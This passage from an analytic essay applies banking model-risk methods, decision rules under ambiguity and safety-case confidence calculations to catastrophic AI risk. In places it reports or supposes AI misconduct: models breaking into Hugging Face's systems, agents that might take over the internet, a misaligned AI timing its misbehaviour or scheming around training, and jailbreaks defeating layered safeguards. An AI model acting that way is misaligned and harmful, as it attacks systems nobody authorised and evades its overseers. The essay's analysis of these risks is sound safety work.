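Backtesting the headline estimate is mostly impossible. A bank tests a one-in-a-hundred event about 250 times a year. The developer in the AI example tests a one-in-a-thousand event once a year. If catastrophes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the developer needs

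$$e^{-0.001\,T} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \ge \frac{\log 20}{0.001} \approx 3{,}000 \text{ years}$$

without a catastrophe. One catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 4,700 years. Ten quiet years rule out only rates above roughly 0.3 a year.

Pooling the records of ten developers would still take 300 years, and would make sense only if their systems were similar and stayed the same. A developer whose true rate was exactly 0.001 would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 years without a catastrophe, so the demonstration would probably succeed only if the system were much safer than the limit requires.

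Banks have the same problem with their rarest losses. The Basel formula for loans is meant to require enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank has the data to check whether it does. In a 2005 note, the Basel Committee explained that it had chosen such a high standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates and other model uncertainties, so banking regulation also relies on a chosen margin for extreme losses.

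Capital buffers themselves do not carry over from banking to catastrophic AI risk. JPMorgan absorbed its trading loss and still reported a record annual profit of $21.3 billion for 2012. An AI developer could set money aside to compensate victims, and this requirement might make it more careful, but the money could not reverse an engineered epidemic. A safety margin for irreversible harm has to work before the harm occurs, for example by limiting what a system can access or who can use it.

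### Substitutes for a backtest

When catastrophes are too rare to test a threat model against, a developer can test its forecasts of the steps that lead to them. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes to check models that rely heavily on expert judgement, as AI risk models do. Suppose the experts behind a threat model give each of 100 independent events, such as a tester defeating a particular safeguard, a 5% chance of happening within a year. If the forecasts are right, the chance that ten or more of the events happen is less than 3%. If the true chance of each is 20%, ten or more are almost certain to happen. A year of such forecasts could therefore expose a fourfold error that would take centuries to detect by counting catastrophes.

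The forecast events must include combinations of steps. In the invented example, a forecast that safeguards fail in 10% of all attempts would keep scoring well even if they fail half the time when the AI's help is decisive. The developer should therefore also ask for a forecast of failures in those attempts alone. In 20 staged attempts with decisive help, the reference model predicts about two failures and the correlated version predicts about ten. Scoring forecasts of listed steps still cannot reveal a pathway that isn't listed.

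Near misses are useful because they happen outside the laboratory, but serious ones are also rare. The table shows how long a developer would need to go without each kind of event to establish, at 95% confidence, that it happens less often than the reference model predicts.

| Event | Predicted rate a year | Years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt in which the AI gives decisive help | 0.1 | 30 |
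| The same, and the safeguards fail | 0.01 | 300 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 3,000 |

More common events leave more of the chain untested. Someone also has to notice the near misses and judge how close they came. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes such a judgement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that a group of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident is good evidence that models will attack targets nobody asked them to attack. The time estimate depends on a forecast of capabilities, which would be easier to check if Amodei named the tests a model would have to pass.

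A stress test estimates what would happen in a specified bad case, without estimating how likely that case is. In 2009 American regulators calculated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. In the AI example, if the safeguards failed every time, the risk would rise to 0.01 a year. If there were also 20 attempts a year instead of 2, it would be 0.1. The developer can then see how much it is relying on the safeguards without knowing their true failure rate.

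But someone has to choose the stress scenario and keep the model up to date. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines the stress tests for the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which both companies kept passing until shortly before the government rescued them in 2008. The regulator had left the model's parameters unchanged while the mortgage market changed, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. AI threat models could go out of date sooner, because AI systems change much faster than mortgages did.

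### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

Government supervisors work inside large banks. Amodei cites them as a precedent for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

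METR was free to publish its conclusions, but not all the evidence behind them. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could state that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

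On 16 November, OpenAI named its own assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns.

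Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that none can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, who help outsiders find their blind spots. This limit on talking to employees may be the most serious restriction for unlisted pathways, since an employee might mention a platform that nobody thought to include. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of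 Altman's promise.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banking. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent, since it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges adds that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

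The objection about legal authority seems the strongest, although Gyges considers it the least important. By the standard of effective challenge, METR has the expertise and is fairly independent in its conclusions, as its criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed, but its influence depends on the company's consent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators, which could remove this weakness if the law also protected their access and gave someone the power to act on their findings. AI evaluators are already ahead of American bank supervisors on disclosure. The supervisors must generally keep their findings confidential, so outsiders often learn of a problem only after the bank is in trouble.

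Supervisors with legal authority can also fail to act on warnings. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, but a Senate investigation found that it did not follow up when the bank reported breaches of its risk limits. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified serious problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The red zone of the Basel backtest avoids part of this problem because ten exceptions raise the multiplier almost automatically, without an examiner having to persuade the bank.

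## Decision rules for when no single model is trusted

An AI developer that doubts its threat models still has to decide what to do with its system, and the best choice may depend on which model is right. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for such decisions, but the rules can lead to different choices even when applied to the same numbers.

Suppose a developer can release a new AI system to everyone, release it to a limited group of customers, or hold it back. The developer has two threat models. The system is fairly safe under model A and dangerous under model B. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. Limiting the release or holding the system back also brings a fixed loss, mainly the benefits lost through delay. All the figures are invented.

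| Option | Fixed cost | Chance of catastrophe (A) | Chance of catastrophe (B) | Expected loss (A) | Expected loss (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Limited release | 1.5 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 2 | 8 |
| Hold | 5 | 0% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

Under B, holding the system back still leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, because other developers have similar systems.

No option beats another under both models. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the choice among such options "the fundamentally hard part" of decision-making under uncertainty.

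### Weighting the models

The standard rule is to give each model $m$ a weight $w_m$ and choose the action $a$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_a \sum_m w_m\,L(a,m),$$

where $L(a,m)$ is the expected loss from action $a$ under model $m$. With a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, release scores 2.8, limited release 3.2 and hold 5.2, so the developer releases.

This rule is appealing because it uses everything the developer believes, including that B is less likely than A. It also doesn't require exact agreement about the weights. Release is best if the weight on B is below a third, limited release is best between a third and 60%, and holding is best above that. Two experts who put the weight on B at 5% and 30% can therefore agree to release.

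The rule requires a value for the catastrophe. If the loss were 200 instead of 100, the same weights would favour limited release, and at 400 they would favour holding. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner deciding whether to develop transformative AI, and also finds that the decision depends heavily on an assumption, in this case how risk-averse humanity is. With what the paper considers realistic risk aversion, the planner would avoid such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

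### The worst model on the list

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no set of weights can explain. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, which suggests they think black is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", which suggests they think red is more likely. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

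Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows for such choices, *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker considers a whole set $C$ of probability distributions and judges each action by the worst of them. In terms of losses, the rule is

$$\min_a \max_{Q \in C} E_Q[L(a)].$$

If the developer allows any weights on A and B, the worst cases are 10 for release, 8 for limited release and 6 for hold, so it chooses to hold. If it is sure that the weight on B is between 0.1 and 0.4, the worst cases are 4.6 for release, 4.4 for limited release and 5.4 for hold, so it chooses the less cautious option of limited release.

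Banks already follow maxmin in effect when they minimise expected shortfall, the current Basel risk measure. Breuer and Csiszár explain that any risk measure that meets a few natural requirements is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Expected shortfall is one such measure, though they point out that its set includes distributions too far from the bank's own model to be plausible.

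Maxmin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do on average under an existing policy, but knows only what share of people prefer a proposed replacement. The worst possibility under the new policy is always worse than the old policy, so a maxmin planner keeps the old one regardless of the vote.

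### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing each action with the best one available under the same model. The difference is the action's *regret*, and the rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_a \max_m \big[L(a,m) - \min_b L(b,m)\big].$$

The best achievable loss is 1 under A and 6 under B.

| Option | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Regret (A) | Regret (B) | Largest regret |
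|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | **2.8** | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Limited release | 3.2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| Hold | 5.2 | **6** | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Minimax regret selects limited release, so the three rules give three different answers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about missing data rather than AI policy, describes an action's maximum regret as the most it can fall short of the best choice. Holding does badly by this standard because it gives up 4 units if A is right. Maxmin doesn't count that loss because holding has its worst outcome under B. In the voting example, a planner who minimises maximum regret does adopt the new policy if enough people prefer it.

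Climate researchers have used minimax regret to evaluate policies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 possible states of the world with different model structures and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, allowing for model uncertainty favours faster cuts. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that applied the rule to uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, and how to weigh the environment against growth.

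### Penalties and smooth aversion

Maxmin gives every distribution in its set the same standing, however far-fetched. Hansen and Sargent proposed a more gradual rule. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2014), they describe a decision-maker who fears that the data come from a distorted version of an approximating model. The imaginary adversary from the worst-case calculation may distort the reference model $P$ as much as it likes, but pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of relative entropy:

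$$\max_Q \big\{E_Q[L(a)] - \lambda D(Q\|P)\big\} = \lambda \log E_P\big[e^{L(a)/\lambda}\big].$$

The developer chooses the action with the lowest result. A low $\lambda$ makes distortions cheap and represents strong distrust of the model. If A is the reference model, the scores are:

| $\lambda$ | Release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | **1.0** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
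| 100 | **1.7** | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 4.2 | **3.7** | 5.0 |
| 25 | 10.7 | 7.4 | **5.0** |

As distrust grows, the choice moves from release to limited release to hold. But hold stays at 5.0 only because the reference model, A, gives it zero chance of catastrophe, and the adversary can't change that zero. This limit on the adversary favours any option that the reference model wrongly gives zero chance of catastrophe.

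The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, deals with disagreement between models. It keeps the weights but applies a curved function $\phi$ to each model's expected loss before averaging, then reverses the function:

$$\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_m w_m\,\phi\big(L(a,m)\big)\Big).$$

If $\phi$ squares the loss, for example, release scores $\sqrt{0.8 \times 1^2 + 0.2 \times 10^2} \approx 4.6$, limited release scores 4.0 and hold scores 5.2. The developer chooses limited release because it has the lowest score, even though the developer still thinks A is four times as likely as B. A linear $\phi$ gives the ordinary average, and a more sharply curved $\phi$ gives a result closer to the worst case. The rule separates what the developer believes about the models from how much it dislikes their disagreement, so people can debate the two separately.

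### Fearing that every model is wrong

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas. It distinguishes doubt about which of the listed models is right from doubt about whether any of them is, two doubts that the older rules tend to blur. In an interview in Orlando's *When Models Are Wrong*, Cerreia-Vioglio argues that "very likely, none of the available models is the true model".

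The theory divides models into two groups. *Structured* models are the ones on the list $M$, which somebody has built from theory and evidence. *Unstructured* models are all the other probability distributions. Nobody believes in any particular one of these, but they show what would happen if the listed models were wrong. The further an unstructured model is from the nearest listed one, the more it costs the adversary. With relative entropy as the distance, the score of an action is

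$$\max_P \Big\{E_P[L(a)] - \lambda \min_{Q \in M} D(P\|Q)\Big\} = \max_{Q \in M}\, \lambda \log E_Q\big[e^{L(a)/\lambda}\big].$$

The analyst applies Hansen and Sargent's formula to each listed model and keeps the worst result. An analyst who is willing to assign weights to the models can take a weighted average of the results instead. The table gives both versions for the developer's choice, with and without the fear that A and B are both wrong. "With fear" means $\lambda = 50$, a level of distrust strong enough that the adversary can raise the chance of catastrophe after release under B from 10% to 45%.

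| Option | Average | Average, with fear | Worst case | Worst case, with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | **2.8** | 7.4 | 10 | 24.7 |
| Limited release | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8 | 18.9 |
| Hold | 5.2 | **5.6** | **6** | **8.1** |

The two average columns use the same weights, but the choice changes from release to hold. With milder distrust of the models ($\lambda = 100$), the choice would be limited release. Distrust adds most to the estimated loss for options whose losses come mainly from a chance of catastrophe, because small errors in the probability matter most there. Most of the loss from holding is fixed, and the models are unlikely to get it wrong.

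Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, within their framework, maxmin is the rule of someone who has *no* fear that the whole list of models is wrong, although most people think of it as the rule for those who distrust their models. Suppose another option has a loss of exactly 9 under both models, with no chance of catastrophe. Limited release has a loss of 2 or 8, so it is better under both models, and maxmin favors it. Someone who fears that both models are wrong may prefer the certain 9, because at $\lambda = 50$ limited release scores 18.9. A developer can therefore use the worst of its threat models and call the result conservative without having allowed for a mistake that all the models share.

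If every model is wrong, a weight of 0.8 on model A can't be the chance that A is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the chance that A is the closest to the truth of the models on the list, which experts can still debate.

Because the formula uses relative entropy, it still excludes any outcome that every listed model rules out. The theory also doesn't determine $\lambda$. Allowing for more errors doesn't solve these problems. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if a model can be wrong in too many ways, there may be little of value left to say about the decision.

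### Who writes the lists

Under maxmin, a single model can decide the outcome. Suppose someone adds threat model C, in which a less careful developer takes the lead unless this developer releases its system. The expected losses under C are 4 for release, 11 for limited release and 14 for hold. The worst-case losses are now 10, 11 and 14, so maxmin switches from hold to release. Minimax regret also switches to release, from limited release.

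Neither rule accounts for how plausible C is. A developer using the average-loss rule with weights of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B would hold, and would still hold after giving C a weight of 0.01. Weights can be wrong, but they limit the influence of a doubtful model.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\lambda$, a longer list of models can never improve the result the decision-maker can count on. Here, adding C to the list raises the lowest worst-case loss from 6 to 10. They add that a longer list may reduce the concern about unlisted models, which could justify a higher $\lambda$ and offset the effect. But the draft gives no formula for how much to raise $\lambda$.

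Minimax regret can also be manipulated through the list of *options*. Suppose the developer in the original example, with only A and B, could also cancel the system and spend the money on defences, at a loss of 9 under A and 3 under B. The lowest achievable loss under B falls to 3, which raises the largest regret to 7 for release and 5 for limited release. The largest regret for hold stays at 4, so hold becomes the choice. Adding the option to cancel changes the decision even though cancelling, with a largest regret of 8, is not chosen.

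Adding a different option can shift the choice in the opposite direction. Suppose that instead of cancelling, the developer could release the system with no safeguards, for a gain of 3 under A and a loss of 30 under B. The largest regrets become 4 for release, 5 for limited release and 8 for hold, so release is chosen because its largest regret is the smallest. The extra option doesn't change the choice under the average-loss rule or maxmin in either case.

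It is reasonable for a serious new option to change how minimax regret ranks the others, because it shows how much better the developer could have done. But a reckless option that nobody would take shouldn't make an ordinary release look better. A regulator that uses minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options in advance, as well as the list of threat models.

### When holding back is also dangerous

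Model C represents a common argument in AI policy, that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will get ahead. If the argument is right, both slowing down and continuing carry catastrophic risk, so a rule to "be cautious" is not enough to choose between them.

Extreme pessimism can favour release even without C, because under B a catastrophe is possible whichever option the developer chooses. If the developer considers only the worst outcome of each option, ignoring probabilities, the loss is 100 for release, 101.5 for limited release and 105 for hold. The rule of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues gives the same ranking at very low values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 97.7, 98.8 and 100.4, so the developer releases. At this level of pessimism, the rule treats catastrophe as nearly certain under every option, so the scores differ almost entirely because of the losses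 from delay.

Under the precautionary principle, governments may have to act against a serious threat before science has settled whether it is real. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's existential threat belongs to a class of disputed risks that could, in theory, require precautionary regulation under international law. That is a good argument against treating scientific disagreement as a reason to do nothing. But simple versions of the principle don't determine which action is precautionary if a rule that binds only some developers lets others take the lead.

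The decision depends heavily on who is making it. A single developer can't stop its rivals, but a regulator or a treaty may be able to. A pause that binds everyone removes most of the loss from holding under C. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. In some cases both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. The paper also calculates how high the catastrophic risk must be for a country to pause even if its rival keeps racing.

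That result depends on the size of the risk. The paper uses 15%, based on expert surveys, and acknowledges that those surveys involve considerable model uncertainty. So a country may need to know this probability to tell whether racing is in its interest, even though its threat models give different values for it.

A developer that relies on the view that less careful rivals would take the lead if it held back has an interest in believing it, because it supports what the developer would probably like to do anyway. The view may still be correct, but the developer's interest is a reason to have someone else estimate how far behind the rivals are, how much less careful they would be, and whether holding back would give them the lead.

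### Do these rules cope with new evidence?

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think the rules for ambiguity fail when people learn something. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Each winning bet pays 10. A maxmin bettor, who values each bet by its worst case, values "red or yellow" at 6.67 because 80 of the 120 balls win. The same bettor values "black or yellow" at only 3.33 because there may be no yellow balls.

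Now suppose the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow and may choose again between red and black. The usual method is to update every distribution in the set. The chance of red could then be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of black anywhere from 1/3 to 1. In the worst case, red is worth nothing and black is worth 3.33, so the bettor switches from red to black.

A bettor who doesn't foresee the change may pay a small fee to start with "red or yellow", switch to black on learning that the ball isn't yellow, and end up with a bet that was available without the fee. A bettor who does foresee it would pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. An AI developer with this attitude could have a reason to avoid an informative safety test.

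A bettor could instead stick to the original plan, but then money already spent affects the choice. Suppose the bettor can pay in advance to win on yellow as well. If this costs 3, the bettor pays and later bets on red. If it costs 4, the bettor doesn't pay and later bets on black. In both cases, the bettor knows when choosing that the ball isn't yellow and can't recover any payment.

Economists have tried to avoid these results in several ways. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggested dropping any distributions that would lead someone to abandon the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should depend on evidence, not on what someone had planned to do. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the sets of distributions for which no reversal occurs. In the urn example, no reversal occurs if the bettor learns only whether the ball is black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein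 reply that a theory of rational choice must also cover the cases where reversals do occur, since people don't always choose what they learn.

Some decision rules may avoid the conflict between allowing for misspecification and choosing consistently over time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to groups of AI agents in finance, with an adversary that makes harmful events more frequent and more severe. It proves that the two requirements are equivalent under its rule. The numbers in its simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the risk from any deployed system.

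Other defenders deny that sensitivity to ambiguity is irrational, since some people still find it reasonable after thinking it through. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place. This is a large gap for AI catastrophes, because a rule that updates weights perfectly is of limited help to a developer that has no good reason to start with 0.8 and 0.2. But the objection about avoiding evidence is serious. Before seeing any results, a developer that uses maxmin should at least commit to running its tests and to what it will do after each result.

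Their criticism doesn't cover minimax regret, and they accept worst-case thinking when an opponent can change the odds. They suspect that people in Ellsberg's experiment take a habit that serves them well against such opponents and apply it to an urn, where there is no opponent. Threat models contain both kinds of uncertainty. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, and a misaligned AI might choose when to misbehave, so a developer has good reason to assume the worst about those steps. But no opponent sets the rate at which honest mistakes bring down power grids, so a weighted average is usually the better guide to it.

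## Combining the bounds in a safety case

Once a developer has measured its doubts and chosen a decision rule, it still has to convince others, such as a regulator or its own executives, and a safety case is meant to do this. The tools described so far give different figures for the same AI system, and whoever writes the case has to combine them without counting any doubt twice.

### From a top claim to the evidence

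*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case that starts from the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support this claim, that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

Nobody can test a system for a type of attack that doesn't exist yet, so Barrett and colleagues sketch a hypothetical argument for the claim about novel attacks. In part, they argue that the developer could spot a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one for the developer to shut the system down. The steps fit within seven days only if there are no delays between them. Analysts record such a condition as a *side-claim*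 so that reviewers can see and challenge it.

The most important side-claim in a safety case about catastrophic risk is usually that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a method in which anyone who splits a claim by hazard must also claim to have identified every hazard and considered them in combination. They suggest supporting this with evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That is reasonable in aviation, where a long record of accidents has tested the methods. No method for finding the ways AI could cause a catastrophe has such a record, so evidence of diligence shows only that the developer searched for them. Anthropic's defence of its own list has the same weakness.

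Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering without much of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. The developer tests a finished system, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

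Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers would need to run an aircraft system for about 115,000 years to show by testing alone that it has a critical failure less than once in a billion hours. Engineers instead rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. AI developers should document their decisions during training, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, but they don't understand large neural networks well enough to use the rest of aviation's approach.

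### Recording why a claim might fail

A *defeater* is a reason why some part of a safety case might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues classify defeaters by what the defeater attacks. Suppose the developer in the invented AI example claims that its safeguards fail in only 10% of the attempts in which the AI gives decisive help. A reviewer could *rebut* the claim with staged attempts in which the safeguards failed half the time. The reviewer could *undermine* the evidence by showing that the testers recorded their results badly. Or the reviewer could accept the evidence but *undercut* the inference by pointing out that the 10% is an average over attempts of all kinds. An undercutting defeater is the easiest to miss because every measured number in the case is correct.

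A defeater is of little use to later reviewers unless someone records it properly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes 16 criteria for such a record. They include who raised the doubt and their expertise, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, what should prompt another review, and how much risk remains after the fix. If a card for Anthropic's assumption that its filters covered all traffic had listed any new platform as a reason to check again, someone might have found the gap in coverage in less than eleven months.

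Counting the records is one way to summarise them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many defeaters have been resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10, but doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A developer could also game this measure by adding 90 trivial doubts, resolving them all and reporting 99 out of 100 while the one serious doubt remains open. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends considering the severity of defeaters as well as their number, which is better but requires judgement.

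Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. In its simplest form, the score adds the probability that a defeater is correct to the gain in overall confidence from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. A defeater that is almost certainly correct but makes no difference to the conclusion can therefore rank first. Multiplying the probability by the gain would avoid this.

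Someone also has to look for defeaters, and the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, who don't need to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But outside reviewers can't argue the other side well if only the developer can see the evidence. METR's reviewers did a fairly light review based on Anthropic's own document, so they weren't in a position to challenge the case as a prosecutor would.

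### How confidence shrinks as a case grows

These cases involve two kinds of probability. One can be part of the claim, as in "this system will cause fewer than 0.01 catastrophes a year". The other is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true, which might be 95%. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20.

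To calculate confidence in a top claim that needs all its parts to be true, an assessor can multiply the confidence in each part, if the parts are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

$$\text{doubt in the top claim} \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n,$$

where $d_i$ is one minus the confidence in part $i$. This holds however the parts depend on each other.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the seven-day argument, which has seven parts counting the side-claims. With made-up confidences between 60% and 90%, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 17%, and adding the doubts gives zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. For a case with 70 parts, the assessor would need about 99.93%, which is hard to justify for a claim such as "executives will shut the system down when the protocol requires it".

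Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because a developer that spells out a hidden assumption adds another doubt to the sum. A vague case can therefore score better than a careful one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose the calculation according to why a claim has several parts. For example, if testing and code analysis are two ways of catching the same faults, having both should raise confidence. This is a clear improvement, but the assessor still has to judge how much the parts overlap.

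A safety case also needs probabilities for its individual parts. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles, to estimate whether eight defeaters in the cyber case were correct. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training. Ten repeats of the exercise gave similar answers. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the method had been better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. But 50 copies of one model can share the same mistake, so their agreement shows mainly that the method is repeatable.

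### Safeguards that fail together

In the example safety case from Feakins and colleagues, the developer guards against misuse for weapons by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, verifying users and monitoring outputs. Such layers can reduce risk greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether they fail together.

Suppose three layers each fail in 10% of attempts, and an attacker has to get past all of them. If the failures are independent, all three fail in $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of attempts. If nobody knows how the failures depend on one another, the only limits are

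$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all fail}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate of layer $i$ and $n$ is the number of layers. Here the range is 0 to 10%. The upper limit is simple to understand, since three layers can't all fail more often than any one of them does. It is also attainable, if the same attempts defeat every layer.

A developer usually knows a little more than this. Suppose there is a common cause, such as a new jailbreak or a misconfigured platform, that defeats all three layers in 2% of attempts. Each layer must then fail in about 8.2% of the remaining attempts to keep its overall rate at 10%, so the chance that all three fail is

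$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^3 \approx 2.05\%.$$

This is about 20 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 2.00%, while halving the probability of the common cause would lower it to about 1.1%. A developer with several layers should therefore spend more effort looking for weaknesses they share than adding another layer.

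Replacing the single safeguard in the invented example with these three layers would cut the headline risk from 0.001 a year to 0.00001 if the layers failed independently, and to 0.0002 with the common cause. If the layers always failed together, the risk wouldn't fall at all.

Testing can narrow the range, but testing the layers in pairs isn't enough. Suppose each pair fails together in exactly 1% of attempts, as independence predicts. If the third layer fails whenever any two fail together, all three still fail together in 1% of attempts, ten times the independent figure. Testing all three together is better. About 150 staged attempts without a complete failure would rule out a 2% rate at 95% confidence, but showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000. Staged attempts also can't reveal a cause that is absent from the test environment. For example, the fault that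 disabled both the filters and the logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms affected only those platforms.

Uncertainty about the failure rates creates dependence too. Suppose the three layers fail independently, but the developer thinks it equally likely that they all fail 2% of the time or all fail 18% of the time. The average rate is still 10%, but the chance that all three fail is 0.29%, nearly three times the 0.1% it would be if each layer were known to fail 10% of the time.

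Banks face a version of this problem when they add up losses. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) developed a way to calculate how large a bank's total value at risk could be when it knows the distribution of each loss but not how the losses depend on each other. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers loans, which are more like safeguards because each one either fails or doesn't. It treats every borrower's chance of default as known, to isolate the effect of dependence.

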